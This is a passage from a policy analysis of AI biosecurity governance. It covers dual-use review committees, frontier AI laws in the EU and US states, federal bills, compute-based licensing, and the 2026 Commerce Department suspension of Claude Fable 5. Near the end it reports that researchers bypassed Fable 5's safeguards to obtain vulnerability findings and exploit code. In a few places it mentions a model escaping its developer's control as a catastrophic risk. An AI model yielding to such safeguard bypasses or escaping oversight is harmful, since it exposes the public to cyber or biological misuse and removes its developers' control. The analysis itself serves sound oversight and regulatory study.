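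They would also start with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic. A toxin can kill many people, but it doesn't spread from one victim to the next. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where several of them work, takes a similar view. It wants AI governance to cover at least the return of extinct or laboratory-held viruses that could start a pandemic and the creation of new pathogens that could do the same.

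Developers would test for these capabilities before release and decide beforehand what result is unacceptable and what they will do if a model reaches it. But a new sequence may have to be built and tested before anyone knows whether it works, and testing a dangerous design could cause an accident. Pannu and colleagues therefore want harmless substitutes that still measure the dangerous ability, though these are hard to devise.

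Virologists may be ready for some revision of this kind. In *Dual-Use Virology Research in the Age of AI* (*Nature*, 2026), Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that DURC policies reflect the risks of AI and other recent innovations. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS*, they also want the policies to acknowledge the benefits of genetically modifying viruses.

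The narrower version also answers part of the complaint about weak enforcement. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, point out that most developers of biological AI models are academics. Academics have employers and usually funders, so a grant condition could bind many of these developers, though it would miss nearly all frontier model developers.

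Whether a rule for specialised biological models is enough depends on which models are dangerous. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that the concern is not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. But Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. If the companies are right to worry, the rule would leave out some dangerous models.

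### How a committee would review a model

Hanke and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a review might involve. They want it to happen before training, and ideally before funding, because once a model exists its developers are under pressure to publish, and once they release the weights they cannot add a safeguard. Voluntary good practice has not made safeguards common. Hanke and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological AI models, fewer than 1.5% of which had safeguards against misuse.

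A model would need review if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, or if they plan to train it on sensitive data. The first condition is often easy to judge, because many biological models have a specific purpose from the start. For example, scientists built EVEscape to predict which viral mutations would evade human immunity. Under the second condition, data would count as sensitive if it ranked above 0 on a proposed scale of Biosecurity Data Levels, which runs from 0 to 4. This condition needs less judgement, since developers know their training data better than they know what the model will eventually be able to do.

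At a university, the principal investigator would flag the project and a review board would help assess it. Grant reviewers could also demand an assessment. A company would use its own ethics board. Hanke and colleagues suggest that each case have at least two independent reviewers who, between them, know about AI, biosecurity and national security. They concede that few people have this combination of knowledge.

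The reviewers would first consider how likely the dangerous capability is, how severe its effects could be and how many pathogens it might apply to. They would also ask whether the model would outperform existing models and how openly the developers plan to release it. Then they would assess the benefits, such as a better vaccine within a few years, and whether a less dangerous method could achieve them. Hanke and colleagues want to combine the two assessments into a score, but they have not yet worked out the numbers.

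If the risk looked substantial, the committee could recommend leaving some data out of training, restricting access to the model, or keeping part of the method out of the published paper. It could also make the form of release depend on later tests. As a last resort, it could advise the developers not to build the model.

Hanke and colleagues want the process to start as voluntary and become mandatory only if it proves useful, so that advice would not be a veto. They suggested that the US government could advance the process through measures arising from Executive Order 14292. The High-Risk Life Sciences Policy, released seven weeks after their article, did not take up the idea.

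The Evo family of genome models gives some idea of what such a review could achieve. Evo 2's developers chose to leave viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The model then did poorly on proteins from human viruses, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*. A review committee would probably have recommended the same precaution, which seems to have worked at first. But Hanke and colleagues note that fine-tuning an open-weight model on the missing data can restore some of the lost ability.

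A later experiment with Evo shows how hard it can be to predict results. According to Engadget's *AI is now making new viruses*, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University trained the models further on about 15,000 relatives of a virus that infects only *E. coli* bacteria. They generated around 700,000 candidate genomes and built the 285 most promising, of which 16 produced working viruses. Wain-Hobson argues in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* that nobody could have predicted that result. A reviewer asked to estimate it before training would have been guessing, and would have had even less evidence to use for a virus that infects humans.

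Developers may also fail to ask for a review. An investigator who flags a project risks delay and perhaps a lost grant, and a company board may care more about the launch date. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest an anonymised register of decisions, which would show whether committees treat similar models alike but would omit projects that no one submitted.

### Ethics review at universities and conferences

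Universities already have committees that review research ethics, but most were set up to protect the people who take part in studies. Training a model on published DNA sequences usually involves no participants. Even when a study does have them, the main US regulation on human subjects tells review boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, which are what a dual-use reviewer would look for.

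*Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, describes a different sort of board at Stanford University. Applicants to one of the university's AI grant programmes had to state in writing the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. They then discussed the statement with a faculty panel, and received funding only after completing the process. In the first year's evaluation, 58% of the researchers who responded felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Dual use was among the issues the panel raised most often.

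These results are encouraging, but the sample was small, the researchers were judging their own conduct, and the study did not establish whether any project became less dangerous. The board's power also came from the grant.

Conferences can reach privately funded researchers, because companies like to publish too. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), an analysis of those statements by Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, reports that the conference replaced the requirement with a checklist the following year. Reviewers can still flag a paper for ethical review. But by then the authors have usually trained the model, and if the conference rejects the paper, they can still put it and the model's weights online.

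Wain-Hobson doubts that review committees offer much protection. He notes that they did not stop several American laboratories from making human viruses out of bird flu viruses. His example suggests that a committee can follow its procedure and still approve the work critics most wanted it to prevent.

### Models with no stated purpose

Risk-benefit review normally begins with a project's purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot state one precisely, a difficulty Grinbaum and Adomaitis recognise. They mention that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has admitted building a business around a powerful technology without a particular problem for it to solve. They suggest that ethical analysis should also consider the ambitions and values of individual scientists. That may be good philosophy, but it gives a review committee little it could cite as grounds for a decision.

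Hanke and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by treating two kinds of model differently. They would review biological models before training, and rely chiefly on testing and safeguards for general-purpose models, which can develop dangerous abilities that no one intended. Some biological models also have no single function, so reviewers would have to ask whether someone could easily fine-tune them for a dangerous task.

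A committee could instead judge a general-purpose model by its measured abilities, but the results are mixed. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory problems. According to the Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Yet when the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little biology experience tasks relevant to producing a virus, access to AI made no significant difference. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet.

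SecureBio, the non-profit that wrote the test, and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The trial dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer models. But a committee would probably have restricted the models if it had relied on the test, and might have allowed them if it had relied on the trial.

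These measurements also cover only the risks. Nobody can list all the benefits of a model that helps with homework, writes software and suggests drug candidates, so the committee would have to assume the benefits are large or leave them out. Either way, the risk-benefit review would become little more than a safety test with a pass mark, which is closer to how regulators treat products than to how committees treat research.

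### What review would mean for the five developers

The university group would face the most demanding review. Its model has a specific purpose and its training data come from viruses, so it might well meet both triggers. The committee could tell the group to leave out certain data or keep the weights private. If NIH made compliance a condition of the grant, the group would have to take that advice seriously.

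The case for reviewing a small biology company is just as strong, because it knows what it is building and can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. Its investors could insist on a review. Some funders have committed to biosecurity checks before they pay for projects, through the International Bio Funders Compact, run by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. But the guidance for those checks did not yet apply to computational work when Hanke and colleagues wrote, and a start-up can look for a less demanding investor.

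Frontier companies already do some of what a review committee would ask. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models for biological risks and vet users who want access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Another edition of Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS* lists SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, which SecureBio called the first of its kind. The review gave SecureBio no authority over training or release. An internal ethics board could recommend a delay, but executives could overrule it unless the company had bound itself to prevent that.

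The foreign company's obligations depend largely on its own government and funders. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, encourages researchers to seek independent advice on AI work involving pathogens or toxins, and its funding terms include provisions on misuse. A British firm with only private funding would be in much the same position as a privately funded American one. Hanke and colleagues also warn that slow or inconsistent mandatory review could push development towards places with weaker oversight.

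Review could hinder an individual working at home only if it had already led the publisher to withhold a model's weights. Leaving dangerous data out of training would help less, since the individual could look for that data and fine-tune the model on it.

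## The case for legal duties on large AI developers

A frontier company that takes no research grants can decline a dual-use review, and no funder can punish it. Supporters of statutory duties would therefore use laws, rather than grants, to bind the few firms able to train frontier models. Under such laws, developers must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and, in some places, admit outside auditors. Those that fail to comply pay a fine. The main difference from licensing is that developers don't need approval before releasing a model.

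The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose duties on large AI developers. These laws determine which developers are covered mainly by a compute threshold, the amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a duty applies. Training computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but a developer can estimate it before training starts and an auditor can check it afterwards against the developer's computing bills.

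### The European Union's AI Act

The 2024 AI Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Every "provider", meaning whoever puts a model on the European market, must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-weight models are exempt from the first two of these requirements unless the model poses "systemic risk".

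The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, though it may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, for instance because many businesses use it. A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a July 2025 code of practice. The code includes chemical and biological weapons among the risks to assess and generally calls for independent evaluators to take part.

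These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw a model, and fine the provider for refusing.

### California, New York and Illinois

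California's governor signed the first American law of this type, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the replacement in an analysis as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

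SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, which it defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. These developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they decide that a capability is dangerous and what they do about it. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which the National Law Review summarises as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could contribute to such an incident is by helping someone make a biological weapon. The maximum fine is $1 million per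 violation.

California's 2026 auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who would check such claims. SB 813 began as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors, with rules about their independence. Neither bill, as introduced, required frontier developers to hire an auditor.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, copies several of California's definitions but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules. Large developers must file details of their ownership with that office or face a penalty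 of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Other violations carry a fine of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that, unlike the other two laws, it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Developers must report an incident to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits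 as part of a shift away from relying on what developers report about themselves.

| Law | Main threshold | Heaviest duties | Maximum fine | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
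| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with incident reports in 72 hours and an ownership filing | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, with a yearly outside audit | $3 million for later violations | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

The laws differ far more in their fines than in their duties. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could gain $50 million by skipping its risk assessment and launching a month early. By the earlier formula, p × S > G, a single $1 million state fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. A European fine could reach $600 million, which would deter it if the chance of detection were a little above 8%. American regulators might find several violations in one launch, and bad publicity would also do some harm, but the state fines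 alone are small for the companies these laws target.

### The federal bills

Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Some industry critics objected to the audit requirements, which one called an "aggressive auditing regime" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

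The draft also had a loophole. Its lowest tier covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue yet could have trained a frontier model without being subject to any of the duties.

Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into separate bills and put the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The bill would close the loophole by requiring anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their revenue, to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay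 for an annual audit. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies meet them. Those companies would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor that would report at least twice a year.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the annual auditor would check whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and the precautions are good enough, meaning that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO has a reason to be strict with the developer that pays it, because it can lose its licence if models it verified fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored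 its advice.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and that the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

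Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill includes testing, published plans, incident reports and regular review by registered outside evaluators. The framework behind it covers companies that develop very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C. that it poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

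Requiring the Commerce Department to ask a judge before it acts protects a company from an official who wants to punish it for political reasons. It also takes time, and the department would have to prove a prediction about a model that the company understands much better than the government does. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the decision later. Anthropic would have to obey whichever version Congress passed, so it has an interest in the standard that is harder for the government to meet, though its proposal would still require more of it than current federal law does.

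Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that the old Congress does not pass before it ends in early January must start again in the new one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but describes the timing as uncertain because a Republican president can still veto them.

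### Which government should make the rules

The hardest political question has been preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how developers build models. The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower in subject but states no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

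Technology companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued at a Washington panel that conflicting state requirements cost small businesses the most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). That is a fair point about AI regulation in general, but it carries less weight for frontier safety laws, whose heaviest duties fall on firms with more than $500 million in revenue. The three states have also deliberately copied one another, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing the same core template. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline.

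On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His own frontier AI bill died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supports the FRONTIER Act but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement that Capitol Releases published. The bill would give large developers a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits, and the government would need time to license any IVOs. If the bill preempted state laws from the day of enactment, a company could spend many months with fewer duties than it has now.

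Trahan's revision would largely remove this danger. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. She had not yet released the full text. But a floor gives up the single national standard that made the original bargain attractive to industry, and somebody would have to decide which of two different laws is more protective.

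### What the laws took from laboratory oversight

These laws reuse many of the procedures in the High-Risk Life Sciences Policy. Both systems begin with self-assessment, because the scientist or developer knows the work best. An investigator attests whether a project is dangerous, and a frontier developer publishes its assessment of a model. An outsider may then check that assessment, and both investigators and developers must report when something goes wrong.

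But the American state laws leave the most important judgement to the developer. A virologist has to use the government's list of seven outcomes, while a developer under SB 53 chooses its own risk thresholds. Illinois's auditors will mostly check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a company with a vague framework might pass more easily than one with a strict framework. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having the government set minimum requirements and, for the largest firms, having an IVO judge the substance. But the IVO would in effect be doing a dual-use committee's risk-benefit review, which would be just as hard to apply to a model with no single purpose.

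Reporting requirements also differ. A federally funded virologist has to report a dangerous turn in an experiment even if nobody is hurt. The state laws count several kinds of events as incidents only if they cause actual harm. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's definition includes loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. But a test that reveals a new ability to design viruses does not seem to be an "incident" under any of these laws. It would appear in a risk assessment or a transparency report, and a developer may redact parts of the published report, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety.

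Companies can no longer escape the duties by refusing grants, but a statute is somewhat slower to act on. NIH took only about six weeks to suspend research funding, whereas Illinois's first compulsory audits will come almost eighteen months after the governor's signature.

### Small developers of biological models

These laws exclude most of the firms that Pannu and colleagues worry about. A small company that trains a biological AI model can fall outside them for two reasons. The first is that training its model may take too little computation. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter for each item of data, so the training took roughly 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about one forty-fifth of the American threshold and less than a quarter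 of the European one.

The definition of "foundation model" also limits which models these laws cover. SB 53's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires that a model be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The FRONTIER Act uses the same words. A model that only predicts how a virus will escape immunity does not meet this definition, however much computation it uses. A genome model like Evo 2 is more arguable, since it can do many different things with DNA. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, images or video, so a model that generates only DNA would probably not count.

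Supporters can reasonably reply that a yearly audit is a minor expense for a firm with billions in revenue but could take much of a 20-person company's time. In a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill for covering a "handful of companies" and sparing start-ups. General-purpose models also reach far more people than specialised biology tools do, including people who could not use such tools. Grant conditions could cover the academics who develop biological models, leaving statute for the companies that take no grants.

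This division of labour works only if both systems are in place. So far the grant conditions barely cover computational work, and neither system covers a private start-up. Sparing small firms the cost of an audit also does not justify exempting them from filing a one-page report before they publish the weights of a model that designs viral proteins.

Legislators could write a separate threshold for biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order did so by requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data once training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded the biology threshold about twentyfold. A low threshold would also cover harmless models, but a duty to report is much less of a burden than a duty to stop, and legislators could narrow the reporting duty based on the data the developer used.

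California expects the definitions in SB 53 to change, and the law provides for a yearly review of them. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let officials raise the compute threshold, after considering advances in algorithms and hardware, but not lower it. If better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous capability with a tenth of the computation, officials would need a new act of Congress to bring that developer under the law. Since training methods have tended to become more efficient, lowering the threshold looks like the wrong change to forbid.

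### The five developers under these laws

The university group's only serious obligations are still the ones that come with its grants. Its genome model is far too small and probably too specialised to fall under any of the American laws, and the AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

A frontier company, by contrast, already has to publish its framework and report incidents in California. New York and Illinois will impose shorter reporting deadlines from January 2027, and in 2028 the company will have to give an auditor access. If it sells in Europe, it also has to satisfy the European Commission. Of the penalties listed, only the Commission's fines are large enough to worry the company's shareholders.

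The small biology company can train its model and publish the weights without telling any of these regulators, because it never reaches the compute threshold. This would remain true however much revenue it earned, as long as it kept to small, specialised models.

The foreign company's duties depend on how much computation it used to train its model. Above 10²⁶ operations, the American state laws as written generally cover it, because they define "deploy" to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. Collecting a fine from a firm with no American assets is much harder, though. Below that threshold, the company has no duties under the state laws, however capable its model is. The European threshold is lower and can apply to a foreign provider as soon as it offers the model in the EU.

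Someone who works for a few days on a home computer is not a frontier developer under SB 53, because they use far less computing power than the law's threshold. The FRONTIER Act is less clearly drafted. It counts "the original training run" together with later fine-tuning, so on a literal reading someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model might have to publish a transparency report. The sponsors can hardly have meant that, and a person planning an attack would not publish a report anyway.

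## The case for licensing and control of computing power

California, New York and Illinois let a company release a frontier model first and answer to a regulator afterwards. Supporters of licensing want to reverse that order. A licensing rule forbids an activity unless an authority has first approved it, and the authority can later withdraw its approval. Airlines, drug makers and banks already work under such rules, and laboratories that hold select agents work under similar ones.

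One argument for licensing is that some harm can't be undone. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier AI, opens with a case from 1937, when an American company sold a common antibacterial drug in a liquid that contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory had checked only the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The company shipped 633 crates, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

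Nobody can recall leaked model weights the way federal inspectors collected the remaining bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine, in 1937. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta shared only with researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, and no penalty could have brought them back.

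The other argument for licensing is that it makes violations easier to prove. To punish a company after a release, the government usually has to show that the company misjudged a risk or broke its own safety plan, and the company knows far more about the model than the government does. Under a licensing rule, the company has to make the case that its model is safe, and the government only has to show that the company went ahead without approval. This raises p, the chance of proving a breach, in the formula p × S > G. Licensing may also raise S, because losing the right to sell a frontier model would cost a company far more than a $1 million fine.

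A licensing rule needs a trigger, so that developers know in advance when they have to apply, and a way to find those who fail to apply. Supporters think computing power can provide both.

### Why computing power is easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is a better target for regulation than data, algorithms or trained models. Large training runs are detectable because they need so much hardware and electricity, and suppliers can refuse to provide the chips. Officials can also measure computation and check a developer's figures. A handful of firms dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the production of the lithography machines that chipmakers depend on, so a government can influence the whole supply by regulating them.

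A frontier training run is hard to hide because it needs so much hardware. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training. By a rough calculation, completing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 32,000 of these chips. With servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts. The chip supplier, the power company and probably the local planning office would know about an installation of that size.

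### A licence, step by step

Anderljung and colleagues made the first full case for licensing frontier models. They distinguish a deployment licence, which a developer needs before releasing a model widely, from a development licence, which it needs before training one. A deployment licence is more familiar but may come too late, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company may use a powerful model internally without selling it. American aviation law provides a precedent for controlling development, since it requires a special certificate even for experimental aircraft.

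*Certified Safe* turns the idea into a procedure, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would run it. The procedure would apply when a developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning as well as pre-training. The regulator could also apply it to a somewhat smaller project if the design is unusual.

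The developer then applies for permission to train. It must describe the model's architecture, its training data and how the model will reach users. It must also predict how capable the model will be at various checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. These predictions determine how much protection the model needs against theft and accidents, so a developer may be forced to pause if it predicts too little capability, or pay for security it doesn't need if it predicts too much. The regulator checks the application, approves the data centres and issues a training authorisation.

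During training, officials inspect the sites and compare the checkpoints with the predictions. If a model beats every existing system a third of the way through training, they can stop the run. Meanwhile, the regulator and the company agree on conditions for release and on experiments to test each one. The regulator gets full access to the trained model and repeats some of the experiments itself, preferably without telling the company which ones. If the model passes, the company receives a document stating how it may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal.

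The company must keep testing the model after release and report incidents. Inspectors can return, and depending on what they find, the regulator can fine the company or suspend or revoke its certificate. A licensing law also needs a penalty for developers who never applied, and it makes sense for that penalty to be the heaviest. Otherwise a company whose model could be refused might do better by not applying.

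The conditions for release are the hardest part to write. FAA rules are extremely specific. For example, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at a certain point after take-off. *Certified Safe* calls for equally measurable requirements for AI but does not list them. For biological weapons, nobody has yet agreed on what to measure, let alone on a pass mark. As the virology test and the Active Site trial showed, two reasonable measures can support opposite decisions. Without a reliable test, a regulator would have to approve or refuse models without good evidence of their risk.

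Anderljung and colleagues were cautious for similar reasons. They thought only the highest-risk AI activities could justify licensing, and that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 might have been too burdensome. They wanted governments to invest first in standards, tests and expert staff. A regulator that depends on the industry for expertise may end up serving the industry, and established companies can afford an application process that would exhaust a newcomer's funds.

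### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a legislative version, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. It would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, it does not require the system to be general-purpose, so it would cover a biological model trained above that threshold.

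The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and the definition of deployment includes publishing the weights. A violation would cost at least $1 million per day.

Under the bill, the department would test a model and report on its risks, but there would be no pass mark, so a company that had cooperated fully could release the model however bad the results were. This makes the bill closer to compulsory inspection than to licensing. However, it also asks the department to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor computing hardware. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

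The minimum fine is also small for the companies the bill targets. A firm with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so $1 million is less than 2% of one day's revenue. The bill states no maximum, which allows a much larger penalty. But like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it before then.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the federal government briefly imposed something close to a licence without a new law. In early May, according to the National Law Review, the administration was reportedly considering mandatory clearance for certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, one of President Trump's economic advisers, compared the idea to drug review. Trump instead chose voluntary cooperation in the executive order he signed on 2 June.

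A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could access either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

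Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the department had not ordered a complete shutdown. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explains that it did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the problem grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic disagreed, saying that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It also argued that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially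 halt" new frontier releases (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*).

The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. It cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department inform a company that it needs a licence for an item that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. According to Just Security, the department has fairly regularly used "is informed" letters to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

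It is much less clear whether these provisions authorised the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that section 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. The regulations also apply to exports, and someone abroad who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that conflict with treating remote access to cloud software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

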